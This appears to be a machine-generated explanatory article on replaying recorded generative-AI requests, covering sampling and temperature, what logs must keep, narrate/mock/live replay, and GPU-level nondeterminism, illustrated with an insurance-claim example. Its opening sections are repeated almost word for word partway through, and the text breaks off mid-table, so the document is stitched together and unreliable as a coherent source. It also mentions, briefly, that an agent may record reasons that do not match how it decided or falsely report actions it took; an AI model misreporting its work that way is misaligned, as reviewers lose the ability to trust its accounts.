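# How generative AI outputs and explanations change when a recorded request is replayed with different prompts, inputs and settings

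## What a replay is and what can be changed in it

A replay reruns a recorded request to a generative AI system and compares the new output with the old one. Whoever runs it can leave the request unchanged or change one thing: the wording, a document, a setting, the model, or an earlier step in a longer run. Developers use replays to check whether a new version of a system still handles old cases. Auditors and other reviewers use them to judge how far they can rely on an existing output.

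Suppose an insurer uses a language model to summarise claims. A householder claims for water damage after a pipe burst, and the model receives the claim form, the policy, a plumber's report and the result of a lookup in the insurer's payment system. It produces a one-page summary that recommends refusing the claim. The stated reason is that the house had stood empty for 41 days and the policy excludes water damage after 30. A reviewer has to accept or reject that recommendation. She can read the file herself, but she would also like to know whether the model would recommend refusal again if given the same file, and whether the 41 days led to the recommendation or only appear in the summary as its reason.

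### How a language model produces an output

Language models work on tokens, which are short chunks of text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage*, an English token is roughly four characters or three quarters of a word; the string "ChatGPT is great!" is six tokens. The prompt is everything the model receives: the operator's standing instructions (the system instructions), earlier conversation, documents and the user's request, including any images.

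The model uses the prompt to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. The model computes new scores for the longer text, and the process repeats until the output ends.

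The temperature, T, enters in the formula. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

so probability is proportional to exp(score/T), and the sum underneath only makes the probabilities add up to one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support system with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action:

| Candidate | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
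|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every column. At a temperature of 1, the system denies the request in about one run in fifty, at 2 in about one in thirteen, and at 0.5 in less than one in a thousand. Someone who sees a single denial cannot tell whether the system nearly always denies such requests or does so only once in fifty runs.

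A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead. This removes the random draw, but a hosted model can still give different outputs to identical requests because of how its servers group and compute them.

Three other settings come up often:

- Top-p restricts the draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
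- A seed sets the starting point of the random-number generator, so that the same draws come up again if everything else is equal.
- Reasoning effort controls how much text a model generates in working on a problem and answering it.

Vendors differ in what they let a user set. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, marks the seed as deprecated and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". It lists reasoning-effort levels from "none" to "xhigh", but not every model accepts all of them. Anthropic's *Effort* page describes a similar control over how many tokens its Claude models use when responding. According to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* notes for Claude Opus 5, that model does not accept temperature or top-p, so a reviewer cannot test how temperature affects its output.

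Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different draw early on can change everything after it. In a chatbot, this may only change the phrasing. It matters more in an agent, a system in which the model's output can trigger actions such as database queries, whose results then go back into the prompt. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a refund dispute, a few different tokens turn an order lookup into an escalation to a human, and the two runs work from different information from then on.

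### What the record must hold

The reviewer can replay the claim only if the insurer kept what went into the original run. At a minimum that means:

- the full prompt as sent, including the system instructions in the version then in force;
- the retrieved documents, as the text that reached the model;
- every tool call, with its inputs and the result that came back;
- the settings, including temperature and reasoning effort where they apply;
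- the exact model version;
- the complete output, with errors and retries.

Few records meet this standard. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, surveyed research on trading agents and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Of the ten kinds of record they ranked, studies most often kept the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence, which the survey treats as the weakest evidence. They least often kept replays on identical inputs. Outside finance, *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared its own trace format with five existing ones and found that none of the five kept the structured content needed to resend an agent's requests word for word.

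Some gaps in a record are easy to miss. A record may list the identifiers of the retrieved passages but not their text, which is enough only while the document store stays unchanged. The model name may not identify a specific version. OpenAI, for example, lists both "gpt-5.2" and "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", and only the dated name specifies a version. The settings in a log may also differ from those in the request. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that logs of runs on Anthropic's models showed a temperature of zero when the requests had omitted temperature, so those runs had used the provider's default. In the same experiments, when the software could not find a valid decision in the model's text, it filled in a default label, and the log did not mark these defaults. If the insurer's software did the same with "refuse" as the default, the reviewer could be studying a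 recommendation that the model never produced.

Comparing runs in more detail can reveal differences that a coarser comparison misses. A later study, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), ran two models three times each on 100 synthetic compliance and data-quality cases. Final decisions agreed 94% to 95% of the time, but the full sequence of tool calls, with inputs and results, agreed only 45% to 52% of the time. In one case, all three runs called the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision, so a log of tool names alone would have shown no difference between them. But one run had searched for past fixes with a different search term and found nothing, while the other two had found a record of 50 earlier cases.

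Worse, records that all have the same gap still agree with each other, which looks like stability. In a separate test, Khatchadourian took 48 completed runs and deleted the first tool call from each record, then deleted every tool call. The records still agreed perfectly both times. This is a good reason to have tool calls logged by software that the agent does not control.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates observations, such as what a tool returned, from a model's interpretation of them. Even a good log mixes the two. In the insurance file, the date on the plumber's report is an observation. The summary's statement that the house stood empty for 41 days may be an inference from that date, and the reviewer should check it as one.

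### Three ways to replay a record

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) distinguishes three modes of replay for agent records: narrate, mock and live.

In narrate mode, a person steps through the record without running anything, so it costs nothing. This is often enough to explain the output, for instance when the record shows that the model never received the policy's list of exceptions. Strictly speaking, this is a reading of the record and not a replay, so it cannot show what would have happened with a different prompt, input or setting.

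Mock mode runs the model again but feeds it the stored tool results. The reviewer can swap in another model or another version of the instructions and see whether the same evidence still leads to a refusal. Vispute and Kadam planned to test this on 50 recorded incidents but had not reported results when they published in March 2026.

In live mode, the agent queries the real systems again. If the householder has paid an overdue premium since the original request, the payment lookup returns a different result, and a changed recommendation may reflect the payment rather than instability in the model. Live replay is better suited to finding out what the system would recommend today.

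Mock replay can return results only for queries that the original run made. If the replayed agent asks for a weather report that the original run didn't request, the record contains no result to return. Khatchadourian therefore asks for an explicit rule for unmatched calls, or a frozen copy of the whole environment that can answer new queries.

A replay can also combine the modes. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system for recovering long agent runs that have gone wrong, restores the run up to a chosen point from its log. It returns stored model responses without contacting the provider, returns stored tool results without invoking the tools, and puts the files back as they were. After that point, everything runs live. The restored part is the prefix, the stretch of a conversation or run that stays fixed before the model continues. A replay's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original state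 and conditions.

Vendors also restrict what a reviewer can change. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, the interface rejects a request if someone has edited or reordered the model's earlier reasoning in a tool-using run. A reviewer can therefore keep that reasoning or discard it, but cannot change one step to see what follows.

### First change nothing, then change one thing

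Dartmouth's *Classroom Activity* on generative AI is a small example of the whole method. Students submit a prompt, regenerate the answer without changing anything, and compare the two answers before they change the temperature.

The reviewer first needs to replay the request unchanged several times to measure the baseline variation, which is how much the outputs differ when nothing has changed. If she instead rewords the request, runs it once and gets a recommendation to pay, she learns very little, because the original wording might also have produced "pay" on a second run. If 20 unchanged replays give 19 refusals and 20 reworded ones give 8, the wording probably matters. But if the unchanged replays split 11 to 9, a single switch after rewording could easily be chance.

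*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes Steward, an experimental system that traded US shares in a simulated account for five months and stored the inputs of nearly all its model calls. One component periodically proposed new instructions for the others, and the researchers replayed recorded inputs with and without two of these instructions.

The first proposal told the portfolio-managing agent to treat certain bad news as a reason to buy less. Each stock's share of the portfolio changed when the instruction was added, but it also changed when the old prompt was rerun on the same inputs, by a median of 1.8 percentage points per stock. The instruction's effect was within that noise. Without the unchanged replays, one could easily have mistaken the noise for an effect of the instruction.

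The other proposal was an instruction for an evening-review agent to state a clear action when it had noted the same missed opportunity three times. On evenings when the rule applied, the prescribed wording appeared in 5 of 20 replays, compared with 0 of 20 with the old prompt. It never appeared on evenings when the rule did not apply. The instruction had no visible side effect on the agent's market outlook for the next day, which agreed with the old prompt's 86% of the time, compared with 79% when the researchers ran the old prompt again. With only 20 replays from ten evenings, I would read 5 out of 20 as a sign that the instruction works sometimes, not as a measured rate.

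## What a replay is and what can be changed in it

In a replay, someone resends a recorded request to a generative AI system and compares the new output with the original. They can leave the request unchanged or alter one thing: the wording, a document, a setting, the model, or an earlier step in a longer run. Developers use replays to check whether a new version of a system still handles old cases. Auditors and other reviewers use them to judge how far they can rely on the original output.

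In an invented example, an insurer uses a language model to summarise claims. A householder claims for water damage after a pipe burst, and the model receives the claim form, the policy, a plumber's report and the result of a lookup in the insurer's payment system. It writes a one-page summary that recommends refusing the claim. The stated reason is that the house had stood empty for 41 days and the policy excludes water damage once a house has been empty for 30. A reviewer has to accept or reject the recommendation. She can read the file herself, but she also wants to know whether the model would recommend refusal again if it were given the same file, and whether the 41 days led to the recommendation or were only stated as the reason for it.

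### How a language model produces an output

Language models work on tokens, which are short chunks of text. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, says an English token is roughly four characters or three quarters of a word. For example, "ChatGPT is great!" is six tokens. The prompt is everything the model receives: the operator's standing instructions (the system instructions), earlier conversation, documents and the user's request, including any images.

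The model uses the prompt to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. The model computes new scores for the longer text, and the process repeats until the output ends.

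The temperature, T, enters in the formula. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

so probability is proportional to exp(score/T), and the sum underneath only makes the probabilities add up to one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support system with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action:

| Candidate | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
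|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same at every temperature, but the system denies the request about once in fifty runs at a temperature of 1, about once in thirteen at 2, and less than once in a thousand at 0.5. Someone who sees a single denial cannot tell whether the system nearly always denies such requests or does so only once in fifty runs.

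A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually handles it by always taking the highest-scoring token. This removes the random draw, but a hosted model can still give different outputs to identical requests because of how its servers group and compute them.

Three other settings come up often:

- Top-p restricts the draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
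- A seed sets the starting point of the random-number generator, so that the same draws come up again if everything else is equal.
- Reasoning effort controls how much text a model generates in working on a problem and answering it.

Vendors differ in what they let a user set. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, marks the seed as deprecated and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". It lists reasoning-effort levels from "none" to "xhigh", though not every model accepts all of them. Anthropic's *Effort* page describes a similar control over how many tokens Claude models use when responding. Claude Opus 5 does not accept temperature or top-p, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* notes for that model, so a reviewer cannot test how changing the temperature affects its output.

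Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one token sampled differently early on can change everything after it. In a chatbot, this may only change the phrasing. It matters more in an agent, a system in which the model's output can trigger actions such as database queries, whose results then go back into the prompt. Hydari and Iqbal describe a refund dispute in which a few different tokens lead the agent to escalate the dispute instead of looking up the order, after which the two runs work from different information.

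### What the record must hold

The reviewer can replay the claim only if the insurer kept what went into the original run. At a minimum that means:

- the full prompt as sent, including the system instructions in the version then in force;
- the retrieved documents, as the text that reached the model;
- every tool call, with its inputs and the result that came back;
- the settings, including temperature and reasoning effort where they apply;
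- the exact model version;
- the complete output, with errors and retries.

Few records meet this standard. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on trading agents and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Of the ten kinds of record it ranked, studies most often kept the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence, which the survey treats as the weakest evidence. They least often kept replays on identical inputs. Outside finance, *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared its own trace format with five existing ones and found that none of the five kept the structured content needed to resend an agent's requests word for word.

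Some gaps in a record are easy to miss. The record may list the identifiers of the retrieved passages without their text, which is enough only while the document store stays unchanged. The model name may not specify a fixed version. OpenAI lists both "gpt-5.2" and "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", and only the dated name does so. The settings in a log may also differ from those in the request. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that logs of runs on Anthropic's models showed a temperature of zero when the requests had left temperature out, so those runs had used the provider's default. In the same experiments, the software filled in a default label when it could not find a valid decision in the model's text, and the log did not mark which decisions were defaults. If the insurer's software did the same with "refuse" as the default, the reviewer could be studying a recommendation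 that the model never produced.

The level of detail in a comparison determines which differences it can detect. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later study, ran two models three times each on 100 synthetic compliance and data-quality cases. Final decisions agreed 94% to 95% of the time, but the full sequence of tool calls, with inputs and results, agreed only 45% to 52% of the time. In one case, all three runs called the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision, so a log of tool names alone would have shown them as identical. But one run had searched for past fixes with a different search term and found nothing, while the other two had found an entry covering 50 earlier cases.

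Worse, when every record has the same gap, the records look stable. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 completed runs, then tried deleting every tool call. The records still agreed perfectly both times.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates observations, such as what a tool returned, from a model's interpretation of them. Even a good log mixes the two. In the insurance file, the date on the plumber's report is an observation. The summary's statement about 41 empty days may be an inference from that date, and the reviewer should check it as an inference.

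### Reading, mock and live replays

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) distinguishes three modes of replay for agent records: narrate, mock and live.

In narrate mode, a person steps through the record without running anything. This takes little effort and sometimes answers the question, for instance if the record shows that the model never received the policy's list of exceptions. It cannot show what would have happened if the prompt, inputs or settings had been different.

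Mock mode runs the model again but feeds it the stored tool results. The reviewer can swap in another model or another version of the instructions and see whether the same evidence still leads to a refusal. Vispute and Kadam planned to test this on 50 recorded incidents but had not reported results when they published in March 2026.

In live mode, the agent queries the real systems again. If the householder has paid an overdue premium since the original request, the payment lookup returns a different result, and a changed recommendation may reflect the payment rather than instability in the model. Live replay is suited to finding out what the system would recommend today.

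Mock replay can return stored results only for queries that the original run made. If the replayed agent requests a weather report that the original run never looked up, no stored result exists. Khatchadourian therefore asks for an explicit rule for unmatched calls, or a frozen environment for the agent to work in.

A replay can also combine stored and live steps. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that uses an agent run's log to restore the run up to a chosen point. Up to that point, the system returns stored model responses without contacting the provider and stored tool results without invoking the tools, and it puts the files back as they were. After that, everything runs live. The restored part is the prefix, the stretch of a conversation or run that stays fixed before the model continues. A replay's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original state and conditions.

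Vendors also restrict what can be changed in a replay. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 states that the interface rejects edited or reordered blocks of the model's earlier reasoning, so a reviewer cannot change one step in place to see what follows.

### First change nothing, then change one thing

Dartmouth's *Classroom Activity* on generative AI demonstrates replay on a small scale. Students submit a prompt, regenerate the answer without changing anything, and compare the two answers before they adjust the temperature.

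The reviewer first needs to measure the baseline variation, which is how much outputs differ when nothing is changed between replays. Suppose she instead rewords the request, runs it once, and gets a recommendation to pay. She has learned very little, because the original wording might also have produced "pay" on a second run. If 20 unchanged replays give 19 refusals and 20 reworded ones give 8, the wording probably matters. But if the unchanged replays split 11 to 9, a single switch after rewording is almost no evidence that the wording had an effect.

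*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes Steward, an experimental system that traded US shares in a simulated account for five months and stored the inputs of nearly all its model calls. Each quarter, one component could propose new instructions for the others, and the researchers tested the proposals by replaying recorded inputs with and without the new instructions.

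One proposed instruction was for the portfolio-managing agent to let certain bad news limit how much it bought. With the instruction added, the agent's allocation to each stock changed, but the change was within the variation seen when re-running the old prompt on the same inputs, which was a median of 1.8 percentage points per stock. Without the unchanged replays, one could easily have mistaken that variation for an effect of the instruction.

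Under the next quarter's proposal, an evening-review agent had to state a clear action once it had noted the same missed opportunity on three evenings. On evenings when the rule applied, the prescribed wording appeared in 5 of 20 replays, compared with 0 of 20 with the old prompt. It never appeared on evenings when the rule did not apply. The agent's outlook for the next day matched the old prompt's outlook 86% of the time, compared with 79% when the researchers reran the old prompt. So the instruction had some of its intended effect and no visible side effect on the outlook, but 20 replays from only ten evenings are too few for a good estimate of how often it works.

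The number of replays also affects what "the same every time" means. Khatchadourian imagines a system that gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Three runs of this system will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%. A comparison between two prompts should therefore use the same number of replays for each.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

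Paraphrasing a prompt should not change the recommendation. If "Summarise this claim and recommend a decision" leads to refusal and "Give a summary of this claim and say whether we should pay" leads to payment, and the difference exceeds the baseline variation, something is wrong. A change in the output when the prompt's wording changes but its meaning does not is called prompt sensitivity.

Changing a decisive fact, by contrast, should change the recommendation. If the reviewer edits the file so that the house stood empty for 12 days instead of 41, the exclusion given as the ground for refusal no longer applies. (She has to edit every document that mentions the period, or the model will receive contradictory information.) If the system still recommends refusal, its recommendation either depends on something else in the file or doesn't depend on the facts at all. A replay that changes one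 element to find out whether it caused the result is called a counterfactual replay. Ren and colleagues describe one for their invented example of a share purchase that followed a falsified headline. It runs the decision again with the headline and without it.

Both kinds of test are necessary because a bad system can pass either one alone. Software that refused every claim would give the same answer however a request was paraphrased, and it would score perfectly on consistency, which is how often replays give the same result. As Khatchadourian puts it, "A constant wrong answer has perfect agreement". A system that reacted to every edit would pass the 12-day test but be useless.

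Deciding which changes ought to matter requires knowledge of insurance, and observing the model cannot settle it. Some cases are harder than the two above. The recommendation presumably shouldn't change if the householder's letter is angry, or if the plumber's report comes before the policy in the prompt. Whether it should change if the householder was in hospital for those 41 days depends on the policy and perhaps on the law. Khatchadourian advises experimenters to specify before the comparison which decisions should stay stable and which may change, because otherwise they can too easily decide that a result was reasonable after seeing it.

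### Reasoning traces, self-explanations and computed explanations

The reviewer may have up to three sorts of explanation for the refusal, and they come from different places.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model generates before its answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the trace is itself a sequence of generated tokens, though it can look like a log of the computation. Sampling can therefore produce a different trace on each replay, even when the answer stays the same. The reviewer may not have the trace at all. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic leaves the trace field empty unless the developer asks for a readable summary, and even then the reviewer gets only the summary, not the original text.

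A self-explanation is the model's account of why it gave an output. One example is the sentence in the summary that gives 41 empty days as the reason for refusal. If the reviewer asks the model a week later why it recommended refusal, the reply is also a self-explanation, but it comes from a new run whose prompt already contains the recommendation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* requires keeping such after-the-fact rationales separate from records made at the time.

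Recording an agent's reasons as it works does not guarantee that they are accurate. In Vispute and Kadam's record format, the agent fills in its intent and conclusions at every step, but they concede that it may still construct a coherent story that does not match how it reached the decision. They defend the practice by comparing it to medical case notes, which are also self-reported and still useful. They also have software outside the agent's control log the tool calls, so a reviewer can see whether an agent that reported checking the payment history ever looked it up. This catches false statements about actions, but it does not establish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names what in fact determined the output.

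A reviewer can use replays to explain a recommendation without relying on the model's own account. The reviewer changes one element at a time, runs each version repeatedly, and counts the refusals. Suppose the original file leads to refusal in 19 of 20 replays, the 12-day version in 2 of 20, and a version without the plumber's report in 19 of 20. Then the length of the vacancy largely determines the recommendation, and removing the report makes no difference. But if the claim form and the plumber's report both give the 41 days, deleting either one alone may change nothing, and the reviewer could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

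## Replays in which nothing is changed

On most hosted models, twenty unchanged replays of the insurance claim won't give twenty identical summaries, even at a temperature of zero, where there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one came up only 78 times.

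All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, including Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Later differences produced the other versions.

### From a rounding error to a different text

Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it stores as 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

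Kernels, the programs that carry out each operation on the chips that run these models (GPUs), nearly always combine partial sums in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit every time. A common explanation for why the order changes between identical requests is that a GPU's parallel cores add partial results in whatever order they finish, but the lab argues that this is mostly wrong for text generation.

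However, that fixed order depends on how many requests the server is handling, which the reviewer can neither see nor control. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and computes them together. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum into pieces, compute them on different cores and add the results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

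Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this account on a range of open models. With the same GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards. Changing the batch size generally changed the results, though less so for long inputs. Changing the text of the other requests in the batch never did. So the number of other requests could have changed the summary the reviewer is checking, but the text of another customer's claim should not have. The exception to bit-exact repeatability was some kernels for models with weights compressed to integers. These do add partial results in order of arrival, and their results varied even when Cankaya held everything fixed.

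According to Cankaya, recomputing an output exactly requires a record of the GPU model, the exact weights, how the model was split across GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at every step. Recording the batch size adds only one number per generated token, but a reviewer who uses a hosted model would need the provider to supply all five.

Rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token scores highest, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two runs that produced the same text up to a certain point. In one run, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, it was "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know", and the texts differed from there.

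Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, compared each token's probability across runs up to the point where the texts diverged. They tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three types of Nvidia GPU and one Huawei chip, processing each prompt alongside varying numbers of other prompts. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern was similar for all the models and chips.

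The softmax formula from the previous section explains much of this. If rounding shifts one token's score by a small δ at a temperature of 1, the token's probability p changes by about p(1 − p)δ. That is 0.25δ when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01δ when p is 0.99. Replays should therefore diverge less often when the model is nearly certain of each token. They should also diverge less often when answers are short, because there are fewer points at which the top candidate tokens could be nearly tied.

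Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding also matters above temperature zero, since it shifts the probabilities from which the software draws. They also conclude that a single run may be enough to estimate how fragile an output is, if the provider returns token probabilities. In the insurance summary, the reviewer could check whether another word was almost as probable as "refuse" where the recommendation appears. But this check could miss a near-tie much earlier in the text that had already determined the recommendation.

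### How much changes

Most of the differences are in wording. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, under three server loads: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Each model's accuracy varied by only 0.3 percentage points across the three loads.

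For Qwen, 2.5% of the answers depended on how busy the server was, but accuracy stayed about the same because the changes for better and worse roughly cancelled out. This is reassuring for a developer comparing two models, but much less so for a reviewer assessing a single claim. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well language models operate particle physics software, reports the same pattern across five identical runs of each of ten model set-ups. No set-up's total score varied by more than three tasks out of 31, yet 49 of 280 combinations of set-up and task switched between pass and fail.

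The effects can be much larger in models that write a long reasoning trace before answering. Yuan and colleagues tested two such models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model at temperature zero under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They also varied the number format. BF16, the usual choice, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10, and FP32 keeps 23. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

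| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 (tokens) | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The 9-point figure needs some care because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was about 1 point. The models are also small and now old, and the 12 configurations mix hardware changes with batch-size changes. Still, a customer of a hosted model can't tell which hardware served a request, so an "unchanged" replay may well include a change of hardware. The number format still had a clear effect.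 On the 500 problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's texts diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Averaging over many runs reduces the variation in accuracy between configurations. Yuan and colleagues also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. The average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 on AIME'24 varied between configurations by 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and by 0.4 points with 64.

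### Making the output repeat

If replays differ because kernels change their order of addition with the batch size, kernels that keep the order fixed should remove the differences. Such kernels are called batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab wrote them and repeated the Feynman test, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

Making the output repeatable slowed generation. On one GPU with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. A provider would also have to slow down customers who never asked for repeatable output. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with eleven simultaneous requests, only one of which needed repeatable output. The whole batch had to go through the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

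The slowdown has since shrunk a lot. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, and that outputs vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and holds constant the few values that determine which kernel the server uses. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard settings. The deterministic modes built into two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) instead always gives the kernels a batch of the same shape, which added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time in vLLM. An insurer that runs its own model can therefore run exact replays with little slowdown, so speed is a much weaker reason to avoid them than it was in 2025.

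Batch invariance applies only within one type of chip, however. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the same requests went to the same batch-invariant server on two different Nvidia GPUs, and the tokens differed in about 58% of calls. The accuracy of each configuration differed by at most one percentage point, and the nine main results that the experimenters recomputed all came out the same way.

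Getting the same output on different chips is harder. Computing everything in FP32 nearly achieves this, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged with it.

LayerCast makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, but it leaves the order of addition to each chip's software. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested seven matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPU. With LayerCast, none of the seven gave identical bits on all three generations. With their own method, ReproFuse, all seven did, and the models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast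 as with LayerCast. ReproFuse sets the order of addition by the size of the matrices alone and uses only arithmetic instructions that follow a published standard. It covers only the linear layers, which do most of the computation, so the proof of identical bits does not extend to the rest of the model, which runs on existing software.

Cooper and colleagues also found a cause of differing outputs that was unrelated to arithmetic. The template for Llama 3.2, one of the models they tested, inserts the current date into the system instructions. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different outputs on different GPUs, but the cause was the changed date in the prompt, not the hardware. A reviewer should compare the two prompts character by character, as the model received them, before attributing a difference to chance.

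On a hosted service, the reviewer can't choose the kernels and may not control the settings either. Google and Groq offer a seed setting only on a best-effort basis, according to *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026). A gateway, which passes requests on to several providers, can also hide the fact that a model doesn't support a setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes sending GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5 through a gateway. OpenAI rejects such a request when it arrives directly, because the model doesn't support the setting, but the gateway accepted it and silently handled the unsupported value. A reviewer who requests a temperature of zero through such a gateway gets no warning that the setting has had no effect.

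### Restoring an agent's surroundings

According to Hydari and Iqbal, an agent's output depends not only on sampling, the server and the tools' responses, but also on the documents and memory that go into the prompt and the rules that turn the model's text into an action, including their retries and timeouts. A mock replay keeps the tools' responses the same, but the reviewer also has to freeze the finished prompt and use the same version of the parsing rules.

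Restoring the files alone is often not enough. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that two widely used coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, return their files to an earlier version but lose the programs that were running at the time, including any half-finished debugging session. Repeating the agent's earlier actions to get back to the same point is also risky, because some actions do something new each time. If the insurer's agent had already sent the householder a letter, a careless replay would send another. The recovery system for training agents described in *Belayer* (2026) therefore restores files, running programs and the model's conversation from the same saved point, and keeps the agent away from all outside systems.

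In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested how often a careful reconstruction succeeds. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, such as email, phone and music, that an agent operates by writing code. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147, using a fresh copy of AppWorld. They called no model, so any difference from the original runs had to come from the environment.

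They tried two ways of handling AppWorld's random-number generator. One followed the declared settings, with a single seed at the start. The other reset the generator to that seed before every step. For a run to count as reproduced, two separate attempts both had to match the archive. The number of matches depended heavily on what Liu and Lu compared:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
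|---|---|---|
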